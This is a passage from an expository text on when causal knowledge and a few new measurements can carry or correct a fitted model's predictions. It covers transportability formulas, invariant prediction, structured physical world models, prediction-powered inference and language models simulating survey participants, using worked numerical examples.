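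A model might still score well on an experimental test through a shortcut, by trying so many settings that it can answer later questions by looking up the nearest result. WorldTest makes this harder by changing the environment. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model may choose poor experiments but reason well about good ones. Researchers could check this by giving it the results of experiments chosen by a person or a more successful model. If its score rose to match theirs, the problem would be its choice of experiments.

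## When can causal knowledge carry a prediction to conditions never observed?

A model that chooses its own experiments can collect the data it needs to answer a question. But people often need predictions for conditions where nobody can experiment yet, such as a country where a treatment hasn't been tried or a planet with stronger gravity. Data from elsewhere can help if some mechanisms stay the same. Data alone usually can't show which ones do, as the causal hierarchy theorem would suggest, so these predictions also depend on assumptions.

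### Moving a trial result to another population

Suppose that, in a trial, a treatment raises young people's scores on a health scale by 10 points and older people's by 2 points. Young people make up 80 per cent of the trial, so the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. In a city where 25 per cent of people are young, we would expect an average effect of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.0 points.

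Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such a calculation is justified, a problem they call transportability. Their formula for this case is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where *z* is the age group, the sum is over all age groups, and the star marks the new population. The formula takes the results for each age group from the trial and weights them by that group's share of the new population.

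The calculation assumes that people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both places. Neither the trial nor a count of people's ages in the city can confirm this assumption. If something in the local diet halved the effect on young people, the true average would be 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.75 points, but the formula would still give 4.0.

The assumption is more plausible for age than for many other characteristics. Pearl and Bareinboim consider what happens if researchers record language skill instead, which has no effect on the outcome but is related to age. Suppose that in the trial, one in eight young people and half of older people were fluent in the local language. The fluent group was then half young, with an average effect of 6 points, while the effect among everyone else was 9 points. Here are two cities where half the people are fluent:

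| City | Why half are fluent | Estimate weighted by fluency | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same ages as the trial, but more young people are fluent | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| B | Everyone is older | 7.5 | 2.0 |

The estimate is wrong in both cities, and researchers can't tell the cities apart using figures on fluency. They should use the trial's average unchanged in city A, but they need to know people's ages in city B.

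Researchers need a different formula for characteristics that the treatment changes. For example, a drug might prevent heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol. If cholesterol responds differently to the drug in the new population, researchers have to weight the trial results by how common each cholesterol level is among people there who take the drug. This works if the populations differ only in that response, but not if they also differ in a hidden factor that affects who takes the drug.

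Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a selection diagram, a causal graph with a marker on every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. The mechanism of any unmarked variable is assumed to be the same in both. If every variable has a marker, the trial provides no information about the new population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a formula from the diagram whenever one exists, but researchers still have to decide where the markers go.

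### Relations that hold in many environments

Data from several environments can help show which relations stay the same. Suppose a pupil's mark is twice their hours of tuition plus the effect of everything else about them. School A gives pupils a prize of £1 per mark, and school B gives £3. Within either school, the prize predicts the mark perfectly and tuition predicts it only roughly, so a model that uses the prize would do better on held-out pupils from the same school. But a £60 prize means a mark of 60 in school A and 20 in school B, while an extra hour of tuition adds 2 marks in both.

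*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this into a method. The method collects every model whose predictions are equally accurate in all the environments. Under its assumptions, this collection very likely includes the model that uses the true causes. A variable that appears in every collected model is therefore probably a cause, while one that appears in only some of them is just a candidate.

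The environments have to differ in useful ways. If both schools paid £1 per mark, the prize would pass the test too. The method also assumes that the causes affect the outcome in the same way in every environment. If school B marked more strictly, so that an hour of tuition added only 1 mark, tuition would fail the test even though it is a cause.

A relation that holds in every environment studied may still fail in a new one. For example, the spring's ratio of force to stretch might change beyond 10 cm. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) adds that the results of causal discovery are hard to check with the data at hand, so analysts may not know whether to trust them.

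### Learning from logged actions

Some fitted models learn from logs that include actions, such as the settings an operator chose for a machine. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, explains when an ordinary model trained on such logs will predict the effects of actions correctly without any special causal design:

- the model's input includes the action and the full state of the system;
- no hidden factor affects both the choice of action and the outcome;
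- the logs contain enough examples of the relevant actions and states.

Under these conditions, what usually follows an action in a given state is also what would follow if someone chose that action deliberately. Medical records fail the second condition if frailty affected the doctors' choices and nobody recorded it, as in the earlier drug example.

Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, show that a world model fitted to observations has an error of this kind that more data can't remove. In their example, payment comes before shipment in a company's logs. Payment may authorise the shipment, or a hidden trigger may cause both. An AI agent trying to get an order shipped must distinguish between these cases, because taking a payment would help only if payment authorises the shipment.

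When the three conditions hold, building in causal structure can still help when data is scarce or actions are combined in new ways. Madapathi tested a model that learns each variable's causes from the data and uses a separate small network to predict that variable's next value from them. An action sets one variable directly and leaves the other networks unchanged. If the logs record the effects of opening valve A and valve B separately, such a model can predict the effect of opening both, provided each network is accurate for the resulting values.

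The experiments used seven simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables. The training logs contained 10,000 steps, and at about half of them an outside intervention set a randomly chosen variable to a random value. A planning program then used each model to simulate possible actions three steps ahead. It rejected any action that the model predicted would push a particular variable past a safety limit.

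The table compares how often the chosen actions broke the limit. A score of 0 matches a planner that knows the true equations, and a score of 1 matches one that assumes actions have no effect. "Corrected" means Madapathi overrode the model's handling of actions and set the chosen variables directly to their new values.

| Model | 10 variables, one changed | 10 variables, two changed | 20 variables, one changed | 20 variables, two changed |
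|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Best unstructured model, corrected | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The logs never changed two variables at once, so the columns for two-variable changes test new combinations. On the smaller systems, models with separate mechanisms clearly did better on these combinations, but the difference between 0.25 and 0.31 for single changes could be chance. The correction removed much of the unstructured models' disadvantage, and it requires knowing only which variables an action sets. The results for 20 variables come from only two systems.

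Modeling mechanisms separately also required less data. On three of the smaller systems, the structured model made more accurate predictions after 2,000 training steps than any unstructured model did after 10,000.

These benefits disappeared when the structured model had to learn its own variables instead of using the observed ones. It then scored 0.68 on the smaller systems and 0.90 on the larger ones, worse than all the unstructured models. An action that set the third observed variable changed the third learned variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond.

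Madapathi also withdrew an earlier version's claim that a structured model had reduced safety violations 36-fold. That model had learned a graph with no connections. The unsafe actions in the test also used values outside the training range, and when Madapathi moved those values into the range, the rival transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6 to 2.0 per cent. The earlier test had measured extrapolation rather than knowledge of how effects spread between variables. The new experiments are more careful, but they still favour the structured model because the simulated systems have the same form as the model.

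### Changing a physical constant

Separate mechanisms help with new combinations of familiar values, but they don't determine how a mechanism behaves at a value outside its training range.

Suppose a model learns how fast a block accelerates down slopes of different angles. Every recording comes from Earth, so gravity always has the value 1 in Earth units. Two of the rules that fit the recordings are:

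- acceleration = gravity × f(angle);
- acceleration = gravity² × f(angle).

The two rules make the same prediction when gravity is 1, but when gravity is 1.5, the first predicts 1.5 times the acceleration on Earth and the second predicts 2.25 times. Recordings with gravity between 0.5 and 1 would rule out the second rule, but not a rule that matches the first up to 1 and then levels off, as the levelling model of the spring does at 10 cm.

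Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, state the general point. If a model may use any function of the state and the parameter, no amount of data from inside the observed range can determine the response outside it. Their solution is to specify how the parameter enters the equations. They assume that

rate of change = θ × g(state) + h(state),

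where θ is a parameter such as charge or gravity, and the model learns *g* and *h* from data. If *g* and *h* are accurate for the states the system reaches, the model's predictions will be correct for any value of θ, as long as the assumption is true.

The researchers tested this in simulations of charged particles on a ring and on a two-dimensional grid, and of shallow water. They also supplied other physics, including a general form for the equations and a channel through which energy could leave but not enter. For comparison, they trained models that had some of this structure but could learn any role for the parameter, and models that had none of it. The models were about the same size.

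| Test | Parameter's role imposed | Other structure only | No imposed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite charge, ring (successful training runs) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Opposite charge, grid (successful training runs) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Gravity of 1.5 instead of 1, water (error) | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.06 | 2,500 |

The errors for water are squared errors relative to the variation in the true motion. In the training data for the charge tests, every particle circled in the same direction. When the charge changed sign, the particles should have reversed, but the models without an imposed role for charge usually kept predicting the original direction.

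Another test used familiar charges in a new combination. On the grid, models with the parameter's role imposed got the direction right 98 per cent of the time, models with only other structure imposed about 90 per cent, and models with no imposed structure 47 per cent. Predicting a new combination therefore required less structure than predicting the effect of a new value.

Training on a wider range of charges didn't help. On the ring, the relative error at strengths of 2 and 2.5 was about 0.45, whether models were trained only at a strength of 1 or at both 1 and 1.5. The researchers attribute the remaining error to the particles reaching states that the training data didn't cover. Knowing how charge enters the equations doesn't make *g* and *h* accurate in those states.

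As expected, the method failed for parameters whose role nobody had specified. Changing the width of a particle made the error 111 times larger than usual on the ring and 7 times larger on the grid. Changing the exponent in the law for water pressure made the error about a billion times larger. Models that received the correct formula handled all three changes. The failing models still returned predictions, although the paper describes them as "refusing" these questions, so a user would need to know in advance which parameters the structure covers.

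### When rival models agree

Researchers can answer a question without finding the one correct model if every model that might be correct leads to the same answer.

Suppose three models of the spring all predict a force of 0.5 newtons per cm of stretch at first, but the force levels off at 10 cm in the first model, at 15 cm in the second, and never in the third. At 12 cm, the first model predicts 5 newtons and the other two predict 6, so a reading of 6 newtons rules out the first. The remaining two make different predictions at 20 cm but the same predictions up to 15 cm. If one of the three models is correct, we know the force at 14 cm is 7 newtons without having measured it or found out which model is right.

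*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, the study of networks that read coloured digits, uses this reasoning to choose interventions. It tries only interventions for which the remaining candidate models make different predictions, and stops when no intervention below a chosen cost would distinguish them.

The networks classify images of three digits by whether a particular digit is large (5 or more). In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers changed the shape or colour of one digit, the networks gave the wrong answer, judged by shape, 26 per cent of the time. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, the error rate fell to 3 per cent.

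The procedure then tested 18 networks to find out what they were responding to. It needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, while choosing interventions at random took about eight times as many to reach the same stopping point. Whenever the correct explanation was among the candidates, the guarantee held for every permitted intervention, to within 0.05 of the network's output probability.

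If none of the candidate models is correct, the procedure can stop with a false guarantee. Suppose the real spring's force levels off at 13 cm. The spring would also give 6 newtons at 12 cm, but it would give 6.5 newtons at 14 cm, where the two remaining models both predict 7. The procedure would never test 14 cm, because it tests only where the candidates disagree.

This happened with three networks that the researchers had built so that an internal value had no effect on the answer, although every candidate relied on it. When the permitted interventions went up to the largest cost tested and included changing that value, 97 per cent of the runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69 per cent of these false guarantees.

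### Choosing an action when the models disagree

Even when the possible models predict different sizes for an effect, the same action may be justified under all of them. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) analyses the rule of acting only if every causal graph not yet ruled out predicts a benefit. If the correct graph is among them and the predicted benefits are accurate, acting will help. The chance of acting without benefit is therefore no higher than the chance that an earlier step discarded the correct graph.

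This limit is less reassuring when the rule rarely recommends acting. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the correct graph is missing, and the rule recommends acting in 10 per cent of cases, up to half of the recommended actions could be useless or harmful.

In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) consider an agent that learns by trying actions repeatedly. Before it starts, they keep only the actions that could be needed under at least one causal graph compatible with the observations. In one simulated task, this left 54 of 19,683 actions and cut one standard learning method's total regret over 50,000 rounds from about 4,930 to 31. The benefit was much smaller in some of the other five tasks. Park and Lee also gave the agent the correct set of compatible graphs, which it would normally have to estimate from data.

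Data from another environment can rule out more actions, even when they don't determine any action's exact effect. Suppose 60 per cent of a population take a drug, and 50 per cent of the population both take it and recover. If everyone took it, those 50 per cent would still recover, and the 10 per cent who took it without recovering still wouldn't. The outcome for the other 40 per cent is unknown, so the recovery rate would be between 50 and 90 per cent.

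Park and Lee combine such limits with a diagram of which mechanisms may differ between environments. In one of their examples, an agent has six actions. In the new environment, one action's average reward must be at least 0.83, and two others can't average more than 0.80. The agent can therefore drop those two without trying them, even though their exact rewards are unknown. But if the new environment differs in a mechanism that the diagram treats as shared, the agent might drop the best action.

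### Testing the imposed structure

All these methods can fail if the structure is wrong, and imposing a structure can also prevent a model from learning the truth. For example, the energy channel in Wang and colleagues' model can't represent a system that gains energy through it. When they tried to model such a system, the estimated rate of energy loss stayed at zero.

One way to check a structured model's assumption is to compare its fit with that of a more flexible model. Wang and colleagues used a model that assumed energy depends only on the square of a quantity, and fitted it to a world where energy also depended on the fourth power. The model's smallest achievable error was about 10,000 times larger than when the assumption was true. Once the fourth-power term was strong enough, an unstructured model of the same size fitted better, which a researcher could notice without knowing the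 true law.

Small mistakes can also show up this way. In one of the water simulations, the true law was a curve, but a straight line was close to it over the heights in the data. A model that could learn a curve still had errors 2 to 17 times smaller than a model restricted to a straight line, both on ordinary predictions and when gravity changed.

Researchers can also check some consequences of a causal diagram in existing data. If tuition affects the prize only through the mark, for example, tuition shouldn't help predict the prize among pupils with the same mark. But a diagram can pass every such check and still be wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any data compatible with their diagram for language skill also fit their diagram for age, although the two diagrams lead to different formulas. Similarly, researchers can't distinguish between gravity and gravity squared using only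 recordings made on Earth.

When existing data can't settle the question, a new measurement is needed, preferably one chosen without relying on the structure it is meant to test. Random interventions are useful for this because their selection doesn't depend on where the candidate models disagree, but they can miss errors that affect only a few of the permitted interventions.

Random tests can cover only interventions that someone can carry out now. A small trial in a new city could test whether a treatment affects people of each age as it did in the original trial. For gravity, the model would need at least one recording from somewhere other than Earth.

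## How can a few new measurements correct a fitted model's predictions?

New measurements can correct a model's predictions as well as test its assumptions. If researchers measure a few hundred randomly chosen cases, they can estimate the model's average error and adjust for it, even if they don't know what causes it. The adjustment is reliable only for the population they sampled.

### Correcting an average

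Suppose researchers want to know how much of a region is forest. A model can estimate the forest cover of every plot from satellite images, but it makes mistakes. Researchers can measure a plot's cover accurately by visiting it, but visiting every plot would be too expensive.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two kinds of data. They average the model's predictions over many unmeasured cases, then subtract its average error on a few measured ones:

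estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ].

Here *f* is the model's prediction. The first sum covers *N* plots that nobody has visited, and the second covers *n* plots where a visit gave the true value *y*. The variance of the estimate is

(variance of the errors)/n + (variance of the predictions)/N.

Suppose the predictions for 10,000 plots average 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.30. On 200 other plots, chosen at random, visits show that the true forest cover is on average 0.05 lower than predicted, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.20. The estimate is 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57, with a standard error of

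√(0.20²/200 + 0.30²/10,000) ≈ 0.014.

If forest cover has a standard deviation of 0.36 across plots, the 200 visits alone would give a standard error of 0.36/√200, or about 0.025. Without the model, it would take about 620 visits to match the combined estimate's standard error.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined estimate runs from 0.54 to 0.60. Treating the 10,000 predictions as measurements would give a much narrower interval, from 0.614 to 0.626, centred on the wrong value.

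Adding more predictions would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 visits. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, the researchers would need about 440 visits, compared with about 1,300 without a model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning studies this way and warns that researchers who count predictions as measurements will plan studies that are too small.

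Survey statisticians have long used this estimator for averages. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and tried it on datasets where they knew all the true values. They hid most of these values and counted how many measurements it took to reject a null hypothesis, such as "no more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms".

| Subject | Measurements needed with predictions | Measurements needed without |
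|---|---|---|
| Modified sites in proteins (AlphaFold) | 316 | 799 |
| Spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 |
| Activity of yeast genes | 764 | 900 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
| Income | 177 | 282 |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |

The saving ranged from about 15 to 60 per cent. In every case, the interval based on predictions alone missed the true value.

### Why a poor model doesn't bias the estimate

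If the satellite model's predictions were all 0.30 higher, the average prediction and the average error would both rise by 0.30, so subtracting the average error from the average prediction would still give 0.57. Any other systematic error cancels in the same way, as long as it is equally common among the visited and unvisited plots. The method therefore doesn't require the model to have learned anything about forests.

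A poor model can still make the estimate less precise. If the predictions had the same spread as before but were unrelated to the true forest cover, the variance of the errors would be 0.30² + 0.36², and the standard error would be about 0.033, compared with 0.025 from the visits alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 0 removes the model's predictions from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With the best weight, the result is essentially never less precise than with either of these. For the useful model in the example, the best weight is about 0.98.

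Researchers must not train the model on the same measurements they use to correct its predictions. A model usually makes smaller errors on its training cases than on new ones, so the correction would be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) therefore says the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the analysis.

That is a problem when the 200 visits are also the only available training data. The researchers could train on 100 plots and correct with the other 100, but this wastes data. Zrnic and Candès (*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023) instead divide the measured cases into several parts. They train a model on all but one part at a time, so each measured case gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. They found this gave consistently more precise results than setting some cases aside for training.

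### When the measured cases come from elsewhere

Suppose the researchers visit only plots near roads because those plots are easier to reach. The model's predictions are 0.05 too high near roads but 0.07 too low in remote areas, which make up half the region. So the true average is 0.62 − 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.63. The researchers would still report 0.57, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.60 that excludes the true average. Visiting more plots near roads would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

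The researchers couldn't detect the mistake from the roadside data alone. If they also visited some remote plots, they could estimate the error in each kind of area and weight each estimate by that kind's share of the region, as the transport formula does with the results for each age group. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some differences between populations, but weighting can't correct for a kind of case that nobody has measured.

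This limits the method's use for extrapolation. Researchers can't use it to correct a weather model's predictions for a warmer climate, because they can't measure a random sample of days from that climate. They could correct the average for the present climate, but the size of the correction might change as the world warms.

The method also corrects only the average, so the satellite model's prediction for a particular plot would still typically be off by about 0.20.

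### Sharpening a randomised trial

In a randomised trial, the treated and control groups come from the same population, so researchers can safely use the errors in each group to correct a model's predictions for everyone. This is useful because researchers often struggle to find enough participants. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 481 of 2,579 clinical trials had failed for this reason.

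For each participant, a model predicts the outcome both with and without the treatment, using characteristics recorded before the trial. If the two groups are the same size, the estimated effect is

(average predicted effect for everyone) + (average error in the treated group) − (average error in the control group),

where an error is the actual outcome minus the predicted one.

Here is an invented trial where the outcome is a health score.

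| | Treated group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average score | 68 | 59 |
| Predicted average for this group | 72 | 58 |
| Average error | −4 | +1 |
| Predicted average if everyone had this treatment | 70 | 60 |
| Corrected average | 66 | 61 |

The raw difference between the groups is 68 − 59 = 9 points, but the estimated effect is 66 − 61 = 5. The model predicted a higher score for the treated group than for all the participants under the same treatment, and a lower one for the control group. This suggests that healthier people happened to be in the treated group, and the formula corrects for that.

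If the model were useless, the correction would add noise, but it wouldn't favour the treatment in the long run, because random assignment is just as likely to put people with high predictions in the control group as in the treatment group.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues lessen the problem of noise by combining several estimates of the effect. One uses only the trial's data, with a standard statistical adjustment for the participants' characteristics. Each of the others uses predictions from a different language model. The method weights the estimates to minimise the variance of the result, so a language model that predicts badly gets little weight. They prove that in large trials the combined estimate is at least as precise as the best single estimate, however biased the language models are.

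They tested this on existing survey experiments. In one, people read that a student group had refused to host a protest, either for safety reasons alone or partly because of "cancel culture". They then rated from 1 to 5 whether cancel culture is a big problem. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 70B received each participant's age, gender, ideology, income and religion, and predicted that participant's rating under both conditions.

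The researchers drew thousands of small samples from three such experiments. In samples of 75 people, the combined method could match the precision of the standard estimate with up to 20 per cent fewer participants. Its confidence intervals contained the full experiment's result about as often as the standard ones did. In larger samples, the combined method's variance was only 2 to 3 per cent lower than with the standard adjustment, because the trial data alone were then enough to fit a good model.

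### Language models in place of human subjects

Some researchers and companies want to go further and replace the participants with a language model. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various kinds of people would under each condition, then predicted the effects by comparing the average answers between conditions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

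GPT-4's training data may have included reports of some of these experiments. But according to the published version, *Large language models can predict results*, the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when the training data ended. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, but experts' pooled forecasts had a similar correlation there.

The correlation shows that GPT-4 was good at ranking effects, but not that it got their sizes right. If three messages changed opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 would have a perfect correlation. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the study, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. He also reports that averaging GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Researchers could run a few of the experiments,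 estimate how much GPT-4 overestimates effects, and scale down its other predictions, provided that the remaining experiments were similar.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a problem that scaling can't fix. They asked both GPT-4o mini and about 1,000 people whether a shopper would buy each of 40 products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. As the price rose, fewer people said they would buy, but the simulated shoppers bought more at first and bought less only at higher prices.

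Changing the price in the prompt had also changed what the model assumed about other details. When the researchers asked it to fill in missing details, a higher price raised its figures for what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost. These are reasonable inferences from ordinary shopping data, where an expensive product often means an expensive shop. But an experiment is supposed to change only the price. A random price can't change what a real shopper paid last week, but it can change a simulated shopper's past, because the model infers that past from the prompt.

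In the notation of structural causal models, the researchers wanted P(buy | do(price)), but the model's answers were closer to P(buy | price). Gui and Toubia point out that the same prompt could express either question. No model can answer both correctly from identical prompts, so this problem won't disappear as models improve.

Adding missing details to the prompt can improve the predictions, but it can also create new problems. Demographic details made the predictions more realistic. But when the prompt included a competitor's price, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never otherwise. Mentioning the competitor's price made it decisive, although real shoppers often don't notice it.

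Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random and asking it to predict the customer's answer worked better. This reduced the error in every GPT model the researchers tried, by between 1 and more than 60 per cent. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth group. The table shows the average error in the predicted probability of buying.

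| GPT-4o mini | Prompt doesn't mention the experiment | Prompt explains the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| After fine-tuning with the same kind of prompt | 0.134 | 0.113 |

Explaining the experiment helped, but training on real people's answers helped much more. The explanation made a bigger difference when the researchers added irrelevant records of Amazon purchases to the training data. The error was then 0.233 without the explanation and 0.120 with it.

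In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on a much larger scale, using 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training data, their best model's predictions were 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers.

Predicting individuals is harder than predicting average effects. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models each prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, the researchers asked the people and their twins the same questions and compared the answers on 164 measures. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and the correlation measures how well the twins predicted which people would score higher than others.

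| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twins were 75 per cent accurate, but random answers score 63 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from knowing how people in general respond. The 500 answers improved the correlation, but at 0.20 the twins still accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

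The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten people. Asking more people would give a more accurate average, but running more twins would help little, because most of the twins' error is bias.

Performance also varies greatly by subject. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave language models some of each person's answers to a Taiwanese election survey and asked them to predict the rest. The models were right 52 per cent of the time, within 6 percentage points of a conventional model trained on answers from the same population. But their accuracy ranged from 67 per cent on attitudes to political parties down to 23 per cent on sovereignty.

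These weaker results are compatible with the correlation of 0.85 because they measure something different. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) suggests that a model may predict how an experiment changes people's judgments even if it describes the population badly. For example, it might be right that a message raises support for a policy by five percentage points, but predict a rise from 60 to 65 per cent when the real rise is from 40 to 45.

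Simulated subjects are therefore most useful where a mistake would do little harm, such as in choosing which of 50 messages to test on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) separates such exploratory work from confirmatory research, which needs valid estimates of effects. For confirmatory research, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) recommends keeping the human participants and using the simulated answers only to make the estimates more precise, as De Bartolomeis and colleagues do. Van Loon and Kanopka's software also helps researchers decide how to divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

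### Choosing the next measurement

A random sample is the right choice for correcting an average, but it can be inefficient for finding out which of several models is correct. For that, it is better to measure where the models' predictions differ, as with the models of the spring.

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by how much information they should provide. For an experiment *d* with possible results *y*, and candidate models *m* with probabilities P(m), the expected information is

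H(y | d) − Σ P(m) H(y | m, d).

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain result. The first term is the uncertainty about the result when we don't know which model is correct. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we did know. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the models.

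Suppose two models of seed germination fit the existing data equally well, so each has a probability of one half. The table shows their predictions for a single seed at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Chance of germinating, model A | Chance of germinating, model B | Uncertainty about the result (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30°C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
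| 40°C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Whether a seed will germinate is equally uncertain at 10°C and 40°C, but planting one at 10°C would reveal nothing about which model is right. At 40°C, a seed that germinated would raise the probability of model A from 50 to 90 per cent. If experiments differ in cost, researchers can divide each experiment's expected information by its cost.

A laboratory robot built by Ross King and colleagues used a similar idea in 2004. It ran experiments on yeast to find out what particular genes do, and a program chose each experiment by weighing its cost against how well it would separate the remaining hypotheses. This method cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It also did about as well as people choosing the experiments.

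Researchers often get their candidate neural networks by training the same design several times from different random starting points. These networks may all share an inductive bias and make the same wrong prediction. The formula would then give no reason to check it.

Measuring only cases where the models disagree also gives a misleading average error, because those cases tend to be the hardest to predict. Researchers who want to correct an average as well as compare models should therefore include some randomly chosen cases.
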